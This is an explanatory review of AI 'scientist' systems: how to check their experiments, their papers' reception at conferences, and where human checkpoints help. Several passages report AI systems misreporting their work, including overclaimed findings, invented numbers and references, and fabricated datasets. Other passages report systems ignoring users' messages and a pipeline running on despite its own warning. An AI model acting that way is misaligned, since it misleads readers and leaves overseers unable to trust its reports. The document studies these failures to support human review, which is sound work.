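Most experiments compare two or more conditions, such as a program with and without a new component. The comparison means nothing if the component was never active. One project that Shen and colleagues examined contained a module that did nothing when the program ran. The AI Scientist's diffusion paper had a similar fault.

Checking a study's reported numbers against its result files will not reveal whether a new component took effect, because the numbers can match the files either way. Even a table of zeros can pass if the files also contain zeros. The reader has to compare the raw outputs with and without the component. Suppose a program answers 714 out of 1,000 questions correctly in both cases. The equal scores could be a coincidence, but if the program also gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 286 questions, the component probably never took effect.

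Conditions can also differ for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Some agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* plotted a "collapse" of self-improvement that was actually thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends requests to a service too quickly. Counting the failed requests in each condition would have exposed the mistake.

### Conclusion

The agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* were weakest at interpretation, as Kosmos was. Maier reports that 552 of the abstracts described null results, and that 68% of these treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. As with Kosmos's null result, the reader should check whether the confidence interval rules out effects large enough to matter.

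These mistakes came from agents that often reported unfavorable results. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and in the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents' journal still flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions.

This check depends on knowledge of the field more than the other four do. Shen and colleagues note that a study's text and code can agree completely even when its assumptions or experimental design are wrong.

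### Rigour and novelty compared with human papers

Ahmad and colleagues also compared 202 of the agents' studies with human-written preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the full texts out of 10, with authorship hidden.

| Quality | Agents' average score minus the human average |
|---|---|
| Claims matched the strength of the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to repeat the work | +1.27 |
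| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. But in Maier's account, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

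The judges' scores are also weak evidence of rigour. Both judges were language models that read only the text, so they could score a careful description of an experiment highly but could not check whether the code matched it. In the same study, all 21 text-only judge setups failed a basic test on text with its words scrambled.

A comparison within one topic gives firmer evidence on novelty. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 core studies on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, with 166 human papers on the subject from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a measure or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. In addition, 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies presented a fix that beat the strongest existing method.

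Most of the agents' studies identified a problem in a test setup the agents had built themselves, and did not propose a solution. The comparison favours the human papers because conferences had already selected them, partly for novelty, while the agents' studies had not been selected in this way. Selection probably explains some of the gap, but the difference between 90% and 20% seems large for selection alone to explain.

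## Submitting AI-written papers to human reviewers

Several developers have sent AI-written papers to scientific conferences and presented the acceptances as evidence that their systems can do real research. The claims are hard to compare because people helped in different ways and the venues had different standards. Large machine-learning conferences have a main programme and smaller workshops, which accept work that is more preliminary. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) puts typical acceptance rates at 20–30% for the main programme and 60–70% for workshops like the one it entered.

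### The ICLR workshop experiment

Yamada and colleagues sent three papers by the tree-search version of The AI Scientist to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop that studies where deep learning falls short and so welcomes negative results. ICLR's leadership, the workshop organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia all approved the experiment beforehand. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions came from an AI but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any that might be AI-written. The team had agreed to withdraw all three papers afterwards, whatever the scores, because the field had not yet set standards for publishing such work.

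To choose the three papers, people first picked ideas that suited the workshop and seemed feasible for current models. They then dropped experiments that crashed or did not test the stated hypothesis. Finally, they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures and excess length.

| Paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 1 of 25 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 24 |
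| Label noise | 1 of 25 (same pool) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Pest detection | 1 of 136 | 1 of 16 | 1 of 6 |

For the pest paper, the developers also chose several real-world datasets and changed the prompt to steer the system towards fields such as agriculture and public health. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* describes the system as working "all without the assistance of humans". This is true of the papers' text and code, which nobody edited, but humans made the choices in the table.

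The first paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two papers scored below it. The first paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions, or about 19th out of 43, at a workshop that accepted 70%, so it would have been a fairly ordinary accepted paper. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but they never made a final decision because it was withdrawn. Sakana AI acknowledges that they could still have rejected it.

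In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, information scientist Jodi Schneider said that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into a venue with a 70% acceptance rate. If each of three papers had a 70% chance, the expected number of acceptances would be 2.1, with a 22% chance of one or none. The result is therefore slightly worse than average for the workshop, though three papers are too few to show much.

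### What the reviewers missed

In the successful paper, the AI Scientist tried to help a neural network solve arithmetic expressions that combined familiar parts in new ways. The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time. The AI Scientist added a penalty for large changes between the embeddings of neighbouring items, the lists of numbers that represent them. The penalty did not help and sometimes made the network worse.

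When the developers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The program had generated both sets at random without checking for duplicates. The overlap matters because the paper was about performance on new expressions. A network that had memorised its training examples and could solve 30% of new expressions would score about 70% on this test. If a better method raised that 30% to 40%, the score would rise only to about 74%. The paper's main finding was that there was no improvement, but the overlap could hide much of a real one.

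Yamada and colleagues found other problems too:

- The paper did not explain why the penalty should help.
- It confused the embeddings with the network's hidden state, which is its running memory of the sequence.
- It credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.
- Some figure captions and interpretations of results were inaccurate.

The workshop reviewers asked for a clearer rationale and for tests on other kinds of network and task. The published summary of their concerns does not mention the overlap, which they were unlikely to notice from the text. One fairly confident reviewer, who gave the paper a 7, described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, so the paper's confused wording apparently misled at least one specialist. Another gave it a 6 but chose a confidence level that meant they had quite likely misunderstood central parts.

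Before submitting the paper, the developers checked that the code ran and implemented the idea, but they missed the overlap. They judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

### Carl and Zochi

At about the same time, the Autoscience Institute announced that ICLR 2025 workshops had accepted three of four papers by its system, Carl. According to AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025), the accepted papers were in the Tiny Papers track, for short papers. Sakana AI said that the track had lower requirements than most workshops and had accepted Carl's papers even though their reviewers had, on average, recommended rejection.

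Autoscience, however, argues that its AI agent Carl had a higher acceptance rate than The AI Scientist, went through the final stage of review, and did not rely on a niche venue for negative results (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*). An ICLR workshop later accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl on using a language model's early internal signals to predict whether it will refuse a request. Autoscience says that people made only minor edits to that paper's citations and formatting.

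Intology's system, Zochi, passed a much harder test when the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading venue for language research, accepted its paper on ways to get around chatbots' safeguards. The preface to the ACL (2025) proceedings lists more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 main-conference acceptances, a rate of about 20%. According to Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper*, the senior reviewer gave the paper a 4, which placed it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

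People verified all of Zochi's results and code before submission and wrote the replies to the reviewers, although Intology says that Zochi passed peer review "independently". A reply can answer an objection that would otherwise lead to rejection. The AI Scientist could not reply to reviewers, but the workshop it entered had no formal reply stage. Zochi's paper also grew out of an earlier version that ICLR workshops had accepted.

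*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that a paper was accepted at the ALIFE 2026 conference, but describes its system as a tool that automated parts of the work for human authors, who remain responsible for all of it.

| System and venue | What people did in the research | What people did in the writing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, ICLR 2025 workshop | Set the theme; picked ideas, experiments and drafts; checked the code | Nothing | 1 of 3 scored above the threshold |
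| Carl, ICLR 2025 workshops | Told the system to continue or stop at certain stages | Wrote the related-work sections; polished the language; edited citations and formatting | 3 of 4 accepted, then a full-length paper |
| Zochi, ACL 2025 main conference | Set the general area; verified results and code | Made figures; fixed minor errors; replied to reviewers | 1 of 1 accepted |
| *The Agentic Scientist*, ALIFE 2026 | Directed the project; verified the work | Edited the manuscript | 1 of 1 accepted, as a main conference talk |

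The most demanding venues accepted papers that people had checked thoroughly. The table covers four separate projects with different models, so it cannot show that the checking caused the acceptances. But because people had checked Zochi's paper, its acceptance at ACL is not evidence of how well Zochi's unchecked output would do.

The companies also differed in whether they asked permission. According to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025), ICLR confirmed that Sakana AI had told the conference about its workshop papers in advance, but Intology and Autoscience had not told it about theirs. Several academics accused those two companies of using reviewers' unpaid work for publicity.

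### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025, was the first conference to require an AI as first author. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argues that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide what AI contributed. The organisers therefore published the papers, the reviews and each team's statement of who had done what.

Bianchi and colleagues, who include the conference's organisers, report that it received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, including the one from Lossfunk.

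The AI reviewers had very different standards, with average scores of 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the papers that experts also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the good results. No human expert reviewed the 174 papers that the models scored below 4, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected.

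Human experts had mixed opinions of the accepted papers. An economics professor found a study of simulated job markets really interesting and its results well supported. The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler told Science News that the papers she reviewed were correct but "neither interesting nor important" (*A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, 2025). She warned that an AI's technical skill can hide poor scientific judgement.

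References were a widespread problem. The organisers' software searched the web for every cited work and matched all of them in only 111 of the 253 papers. A missing match does not prove that a reference is invented, but some authors said that a high proportion of the references their AI supplied were invented or barely relevant. The AI used by the economist Min Min Fong's team, which studied car towing in San Francisco, kept giving the wrong date for a change in the rules. She discovered the error only by checking the original source.

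### How much AI did, and whether it mattered

Each team rated the AI's share of the work at four stages on a scale from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI). D ratings were more common at later stages. David Powers, a computer scientist who attended, said in the Science Media Centre's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* (2025) that less than a third of submissions were rated D for developing the hypothesis, almost half for data analysis, and over half for writing.

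The checklist in *LECTOR* (2025), a paper on adaptive learning, shows what such ratings can involve. People supplied the initial direction and some starting papers. The AI developed the hypothesis, ran the experiments, analysed the data and wrote the text. People checked the analysis and did the few writing tasks the AI had repeatedly failed at.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that accepted papers involved more human guidance, but their percentages suggest a more limited pattern. The last column below is calculated from their figures, which are consistent with 47 accepted papers, so one checklist was probably missing.

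| AI's declared share of the work | Submissions | Accepted papers | Approximate acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at all four stages | 23.3% | 14.9% | 12% |
| More than half at every stage, but less than 95% at one or more | 33.4% | 40.4% | 22% |
| Half or less at one or more stages | 43.3% | 44.7% | 19% |

Papers that were almost entirely the work of AI did worst. Among the rest, papers with a smaller human contribution did about as well as those with a much larger one. Some human involvement may therefore have helped, but there was no sign that more was better.

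Even the first difference is uncertain, because a gap this large would appear about one time in eight if almost wholly AI-made papers were as likely to succeed as the rest. The ratings are also the authors' own estimates, and people who stayed involved may have been more careful in other ways. Most teams used general-purpose chatbots, and only 16.7% of the accepted papers used a specialised research agent, so the results are weak evidence about pipelines such as The AI Scientist.

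### What an acceptance proves

An acceptance shows that people who know the field read a paper and thought it good enough for that venue. This is an achievement for a machine, and a considerable one at ACL. How much we can learn about the system from it depends on how many of its other papers failed, how consistent the reviewers were and what they could check.

Rejected papers matter because a company can choose what to announce. If each paper from a system has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. Likewise, if ten companies each submit one such paper, at least one will probably announce an acceptance, and the public may never hear about the rejections. Sakana AI and Autoscience both reported how many workshop papers they submitted, and Intology says it sent only one to ACL. Buntz gives no such number for Carl's full-length paper.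 Outsiders often can't check these counts, because many venues keep rejected submissions private.

Reviewers also disagree a lot. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other, though that was nearly three times the chance of a rejected paper. A paper with very high scores, such as Zochi's, would probably have better than even odds on a second attempt, and one near the threshold would have worse.

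Finally, reviewers rarely rerun the code. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that they often lack the time to reproduce results. The overlap in The AI Scientist's paper was easy to find in the code but nearly impossible to find in the text. Nihar Shah, who caught two systems making up datasets, proposes in Undark that journals and conferences audit the code and logs of AI-run research. Agents4Science has tried a version of this, described in its *Paper Submissions*, in which an agent audited the submitted code.

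An acceptance is therefore better evidence about the paper than about the system that produced it. To learn what a system usually produces, a venue would need a random sample of the system's papers and their underlying files.

### The developers' case for blind review

Yamada and colleagues call blind peer review perhaps the fairest test of their system, because the same reviewers judge AI-written and human-written papers. A reviewer who knows a machine wrote a paper may look for faults or be too easily impressed. The graders in the shadow evaluations, for example, knew they were reading an AI's work. Sakana AI suggests that reviewers might need to judge the science before learning who produced it. Intology also argues that people should judge a contribution by its substance rather than its source.

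This is a good argument for hiding a paper's origin from reviewers, but not for hiding it from the venue. In Sakana AI's experiment, the organisers knew which papers were AI-written, the reviewers knew only that some were, and anyone who objected could opt out. The company submitted only three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. Telling reviewers that some submissions were AI-written may have made them more suspicious, but at least this would have affected human and AI papers alike.

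A blind test also does not determine who is responsible for a paper once it is published. Pennock argues that an AI cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its contributions. The human scientists could disclose the AI's role to readers after a blind review, if the venue had known about it from the start.

### How venues had responded by late 2026

ICLR's main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, and authors who use AI must say how. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that venues usually lack reliable tools for detecting AI-generated work. Such rules therefore depend mainly on authors disclosing their AI use honestly.

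Invented references are easier to police because anyone can check whether a reference exists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found about 300 papers with invented references at ACL and related conferences. Half were from EMNLP 2025, which had accepted more than 100 of them. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for these conferences, now lists fabricated citations as grounds for rejecting a paper without full review, and it can do so at any point, even after the reviews are in.

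Reviewers use AI too. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* reports that some authors withdrew papers from ICLR 2026 because they believed a language model had written their reviews. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, set two policies for 2026. One banned reviewers from using language models, while the other let them use the models to understand papers and polish their comments. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken rules they had agreed to. A third conference, AAAI, now gives authors AI reviews alongside the human ones.

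The number of papers may be the hardest problem. Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, says the successful workshop paper cost about $140. Cowan says of Autoscience, "Sometimes we produce more papers than we can even read ourselves."

On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it called the cap a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. The cap cannot do much if the growth comes from many people posting one or two papers each.

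STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its submission rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but each author can submit at most five papers. STOC has also replaced blind review with public, named submissions to hold authors accountable. Even with this limit on papers, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions.

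Each STOC submission also needs a video in which an author explains the work. A paper from a fully autonomous run could meet this requirement only if a person later learned the work well enough to explain it.

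## Placing human decisions in the workflow

The last section compared papers from different systems. Running one system on the same topics with and without people is a better way to measure what human help contributes. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest such test so far, which also varied the points at which people gave guidance.

### One pipeline in seven modes

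AutoResearchClaw turns a research idea into a paper in 23 stages.

| Stages | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sets a goal and splits the problem into smaller questions |
| 3–7 | Searches, screens and summarises the literature |
| 8–9 | Writes hypotheses and designs the experiment |
| 10–13 | Writes the code, plans computing time, runs the experiment and repairs failures |
| 14–15 | Analyses the results and decides whether to go on |
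| 16–19 | Outlines, drafts, reviews and revises the paper |
| 20–23 | Scores the paper, stores lessons for later runs, exports the files and checks citations |

At stage 8, three agents debate the hypotheses. One proposes bold ideas, one checks whether they are feasible, and one looks for weaknesses. A similar panel debates the results at stage 14. If the results are poor, the pipeline can adjust the experiment and rerun it, or return to stage 8 for new hypotheses.

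The pipeline also keeps a registry of every number its experiments produced. The writing agent can read the registry but cannot change it. Once there is a draft, software checks each number in the abstract, experiments and results sections against the registry, and rejects the paper if a number has no match.

Liu and colleagues defined seven modes, from no human input to approval at every stage, and ran each mode once on the same ten topics. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

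| Mode | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted, as a share of valid papers | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 5, 9, 20 | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| CoPilot | 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight, at phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
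| Pre-Experiment | 5, 8, 9 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 14, 17, 20 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

The published acceptance rates leave out topics on which a run failed. The last column, calculated from the others, includes those topics. On this measure CoPilot still comes first, with seven acceptable papers from ten topics. Its six checkpoints cover the choice of literature, the hypotheses, the experimental design, the analysis, the draft and the final quality check. It can also pause when the system's estimate of its own uncertainty is high.

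A failed run that produces no paper is better for readers than a completed run that produces a misleading one. Of the 13 failures across all modes, 11 happened at stage 17, where the pipeline stops without drafting a paper if it has no usable result.

### Early guidance, late guidance

Guidance before the experiment mostly corrected overly ambitious plans. On topic T02, a comparison of methods for combining several models, the original design had 240 combinations of conditions. The guidance cut these to a feasible 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But a feasible experiment can still lead to a paper that claims too much, and nobody corrected the claims in Pre-Experiment mode. Papers from this mode scored barely higher than those from Full-Auto.

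Guidance after the experiment could correct the claims, but only if the experiment had produced something to write about. In Post-Experiment mode, four of the ten runs ended without a valid paper.

Topic T10 shows why late guidance cannot fix a failed experiment. The question was which form of cross-validation works best for choosing a model when data are scarce. Cross-validation repeatedly holds back part of the data to estimate how a model will do on new cases. In the Full-Auto run, the results showed exactly zero bias and zero variance for all eight methods. The pipeline's checks warned that the conditions were identical, but the run continued and produced a complete paper. The paper passed the registry check because the zeros were real outputs. An editor could have revised the paper to say that the experiment had not answered the question, but could not have supplied the answer.

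In the CoPilot run, the system had guidance to check that the methods gave different results, that one slow method would finish in time, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. The run compared nine procedures and found measurable differences between them. Its paper scored 8, and the Full-Auto paper scored 4.

Gate-Only fits the same explanation. It has three checkpoints, like the early-only and late-only modes, but they are split between the stages before and after the experiment. It produced five acceptable papers, while the early-only and late-only modes produced three each.

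### How far to trust the ranking

With ten topics per mode, chance could explain much of the ranking. Full-Auto and CoPilot together had nine acceptances in 20 runs. If the mode made no difference, the probability that exactly two of the nine would fall to Full-Auto is

C(10,2) × C(10,7) / C(20,9) = 0.032

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the more extreme splits gives 0.035, and counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to about 0.07, which is the p-value of a two-sided Fisher test. A gap as large as 2 against 7 would appear about one time in 14 even if guidance did nothing, so it is weak evidence that guidance has an effect. For the gap between Step-by-Step and CoPilot, 5 against 7, the same test gives about 0.65, which is no evidence of a difference.

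Those two modes differ more clearly in their mean scores, with CoPilot scoring 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step on matched topics. The gap is hard to explain, because Step-by-Step covers all six of CoPilot's main checkpoints, and Liu and colleagues say that every mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered. They suggest that the extra approvals added noise. The number of interventions is also unclear, because they report 19 for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step in the text but 6 and 23 in the results table.

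The software inserted scripted interventions at set stages, and no live person took part. *Agon* (2026), which describes a rival system, criticises the test for this. Unlike a script, a person might get bored by the fifteenth approval, misread a graph, or notice something the script's author did not expect. The results therefore show what well-aimed comments can do, but give little evidence of whether a busy researcher would make them.

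The scoring was also automated. The two T10 scores came from stage 20, the pipeline's own quality check. If the other scores did too, any mode with guidance at stage 20 had an advantage, because the guidance entered at the stage that produced the score. Full-Auto and Pre-Experiment, which had no guidance there, have the two lowest means in the table.

The topics were also small, each needing less than ten minutes on a single processor core, so a wasted experiment used little time or computing power. Early guidance would probably be more useful in research where one run takes a week.

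The team's other comparison covered 25 topics but stopped before the writing stage. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596, while The AI Scientist-v2, running on the same language model, scored 0.419. The choice of system affected the score more than human guidance did. Nearly four-fifths of CoPilot's lead over Full-Auto came from better analysis of the results, and very little came from better code.

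### Without the registry

Liu and colleagues also tested the system without human input, removing one part at a time. They ran each version three times per topic and kept the best paper.

With the full system in place, three of the ten papers were good enough to accept. Without the registry and its checks, the number rose to five, but when people inspected those five, they found that three contained invented values that appeared in no measurement record, which left only two acceptable papers without invented numbers.

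The scorer evidently missed the invented numbers. The registry, a program that compares numbers with the logs, did this job better and needs no human time. But it could not recognise that T10's zeros were useless, and judging that is a better use of a person's attention.

### Live researchers at every step

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier test with real people. In the system's autonomous mode, a person supplies a research idea and the agents do the rest. In co-pilot mode, the system stops after each step, such as the literature review or the plan, and a researcher either approves the work or sends it back with notes.

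Volunteer doctoral students reviewed the autonomous papers, and outside researchers reviewed the co-pilot ones. The table compares autonomous and co-pilot papers produced mainly with the same model, o1-mini.

| Reviewers' average score | Autonomous | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.7 | 2.38 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.2 | 2.25 |
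| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.2 | 2.13 |

Guidance made the papers sounder and clearer but no more important. They still scored well below 5.85, the average for accepted NeurIPS papers in 2024. The test was also very small, with only five autonomous papers for comparison. The co-pilot averages all look like averages of four or eight scores, which suggests that only four researchers took part and wrote two papers each.

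The researchers who guided the agents rated their own papers 2.38 out of 5 for experimental quality, lower than the 3.2 that volunteers had given the autonomous papers. The developers attributed this to the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out exactly what the researchers had in mind. The lower score may partly reflect higher expectations, since someone with a clear plan is more likely to notice departures from it.

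*Agent Laboratory* also gives a reason to distrust automated scores in tests like these. An automated reviewer gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, above the average for accepted papers, but human reviewers gave the same papers an average of 3.8.

Other tests with live researchers cover only part of a project. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared proposals from researchers working with an AI to those from researchers working with another person. Human judges rated the two groups' proposals about equally. The two proposals addressed the same question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between topics could have hidden a modest effect. The Glasgow chemistry trial, in which chemists picked from an algorithm's shortlist, remains the clearest case of live people improving on a machine's choices, but it also had only a few runs.

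Involving a person can also stop a system from finishing its task. In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), agents worked with simulated users on tasks such as writing a related-work section. They completed fewer tasks within 30 steps than agents working alone, but their completed work was better. In 46% of the failures the researchers examined, the agent had ignored the user's messages. A checkpoint is useful only if the system acts on the person's answer, so it makes sense to test whether it does before a long run.

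### Broader goals and stalled runs

How much guidance a system needs depends on the task. In *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) tested this with data-to-paper, a pipeline that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a paper from a dataset in 17 steps.

The team gave data-to-paper the data and goal of a published study on how deep to place a breathing tube in a child. The original goal required several machine-learning models and a comparison with existing formulas. Working alone, the system made serious errors in 90% of its runs. Narrowing the goal to fewer models, with the same data, cut the error rate to 10–20%.

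The team then went back to the original goal and guided three runs. Two or three one-sentence comments per run, usually about the code, were enough to make all three papers accurate. If comments made no difference and each run had a 10% chance of success, the probability of three successes in a row would be 0.001, so the evidence is stronger than the small number of runs suggests. But the people who wrote the comments had built the system and had a published answer to compare with, and a researcher working on a new question would have neither advantage.

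As the goal became broader, the pipeline's analysis step needed more rounds of correction before its code passed the automatic checks. A long series of repairs is therefore a good reason to bring in a person. Current models could probably handle this goal alone, but they will have limits too.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, suggest that human guidance helps most in runs that would otherwise fail. They compared an autonomous paper by their system, PaperClaw, with one that a person had helped refine. They report a tie at 7.0 out of 10, although their table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. The two papers scored the same for soundness and experimental rigour, but the guided paper scored higher for clarity (8.0 against 7.1). Another autonomous run stalled after a feasibility check, and its draft, which had no measured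 results, scored 3.0.

This evidence is weak because the papers were on different topics, a language model scored them, and nobody reran the stalled project with human help. The idea is still plausible, because a person can supply a missing dataset or scale back an impossible plan, while a run that is going well has less room to improve.

### A researcher's taste on file

Some human guidance is mainly for choosing which direction to explore, not for catching errors. Autonomous systems tend to keep refining whatever already scores best, a weakness that *The Agentic Scientist* attributes partly to a limited "ideation radius". A person could redirect them, but would have to be available whenever a choice came up.

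Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tried replacing the person who guides the research with a written record. They interviewed a researcher about what makes an experiment worth doing and stored the answers in a program called kkanbu. Other agents, which were studying how a four-legged robot can cross a simulated obstacle field, consulted kkanbu on what to read, which experiment to propose, what to examine in the results and which question to take up next.

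The team ran the same system with and without kkanbu on 11 lines of research. In both versions, the agents had to write down a prediction, and the result that would count against it, before each experiment. They could not change either afterwards.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses rejected, out of completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
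| Best newly trained controller (weighted success rate) | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| Best result of any kind | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Experiments that adapted a controller while it was in use | 5 | 0 |

Neither version started chasing a higher score for its own sake. Without kkanbu, for instance, the agents recorded an improvement of 2.6 points as a failed prediction because they had set the threshold at 3. Fixing predictions in advance seems to have kept their assessments honest without guidance from a person's taste.

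Kkanbu widened the range of the search. Only the agents that consulted it tried adapting a finished controller during use, which led to the 92.4% score. The team picked the best of five settings using the same test that produced this score, so it is probably a little too high. Kkanbu also carried lessons from one line of research to another. Without it, agents in seven separate lines identified the same fault in their training examples before one of them fixed it. But the ideas kkanbu favoured most included the failures that used the most resources.

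Zhang and colleagues do not claim that kkanbu improved the scores. A different researcher operated each version, so the operators may partly explain even the difference in direction. The instructions common to both versions also reflected the same researcher's taste, which may have left kkanbu with less to add.

### How much time people spend

Records from individual projects give some idea of how often people step in. In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), agents spent 20 days developing a program for the game Hearthstone Battlegrounds and ran about 10,000 experiments. People sent 418 messages, 0.6% of the total, to set goals and settle unclear rules of the game. If each message took two minutes, that would be about 14 hours of work.

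A few human interventions can strongly influence a project. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) lists only four during a statistics project, but one of them sent the agents back to find a more significant idea. *Grounded autonomous research* (2026) reports no human decisions on scientific direction in a computational physics project, where 38 of 44 sessions ran without any typed input. However, people added three general principles to the system's knowledge base after it had failed to reproduce published results. The developers classify these additions as operational, but the additions also count as guidance because they changed how later sessions worked.

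### A procedure for choosing checkpoints

A checkpoint is worth its time if

p × d × L > t

where p is the chance of a serious error at that point, d is the chance that the reviewer will catch it, L is the number of hours lost if nobody does, and t is the number of hours the check takes. Suppose a design has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, a reviewer would catch half of such flaws, and a missed one wastes ten hours. A half-hour check then saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 hours on average. Approving a paper's outline is different. With a 5% chance of error, the same detection rate and one hour at stake, it saves a minute and a half.

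The table applies this to a small computational project. The hours are rough estimates for a reviewer who knows the field, because none of the studies timed people at separate checkpoints. For comparison, the experts in Co-Scientist's leukaemia study spent about four hours in total.

| Checkpoint | What the person decides | Human time | Error it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and closest papers | Whether the question is open and worth the money | 1–2 hours | Repeating known work; a trivial result |
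| Experimental design | Whether the planned comparison could settle the question within the budget | 30–60 minutes | An impossible plan, as in T02; a test too easy to fail |
| Code and first outputs | Whether the code follows the plan and the conditions give different results | 30–60 minutes | Identical conditions, as in T10; leaked answers; a substituted method |
| Analysis | Whether the conclusion follows, and whether to continue, revise or start again | 30–60 minutes | Overstated findings; giving up on an idea too early |
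| Finished paper | Whether the main numbers, key citations and claims stand up | 2–4 hours | Publishing a false or misattributed result |

All five take between four and a half and nine hours. Someone with only an hour or two should probably spend it on the design and the first outputs, and treat any results as unchecked. The final check has to happen before anyone publishes or relies on the paper, because the harm from a false result is hard to measure in hours. *HLER* (2026), a pipeline for economic research, similarly stops for people to choose a hypothesis, judge intermediate results and decide whether a manuscript deserves more work.

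To set up the checkpoints:

1. Find the steps after which a mistake becomes expensive, and put a checkpoint just before each. With o1-mini, Agent Laboratory took less than a minute to write a plan and about 35 minutes to run the experiments, so the plan is the cheaper thing to send back. In a physical laboratory, add a checkpoint before any step that uses up scarce materials or could hurt someone.
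2. Let software check whatever it can, such as whether each number matches the logs, and make it stop the run when a check fails. In T10 the software detected the identical conditions, but its warning stopped nothing.
3. Require a small trial run before the full experiment, so that the person can look at real outputs while changes are still cheap.
4. Ask the person a specific question and show the evidence beside it. "Do these eight methods give different results?" is more likely to expose a fault than a button marked "approve".
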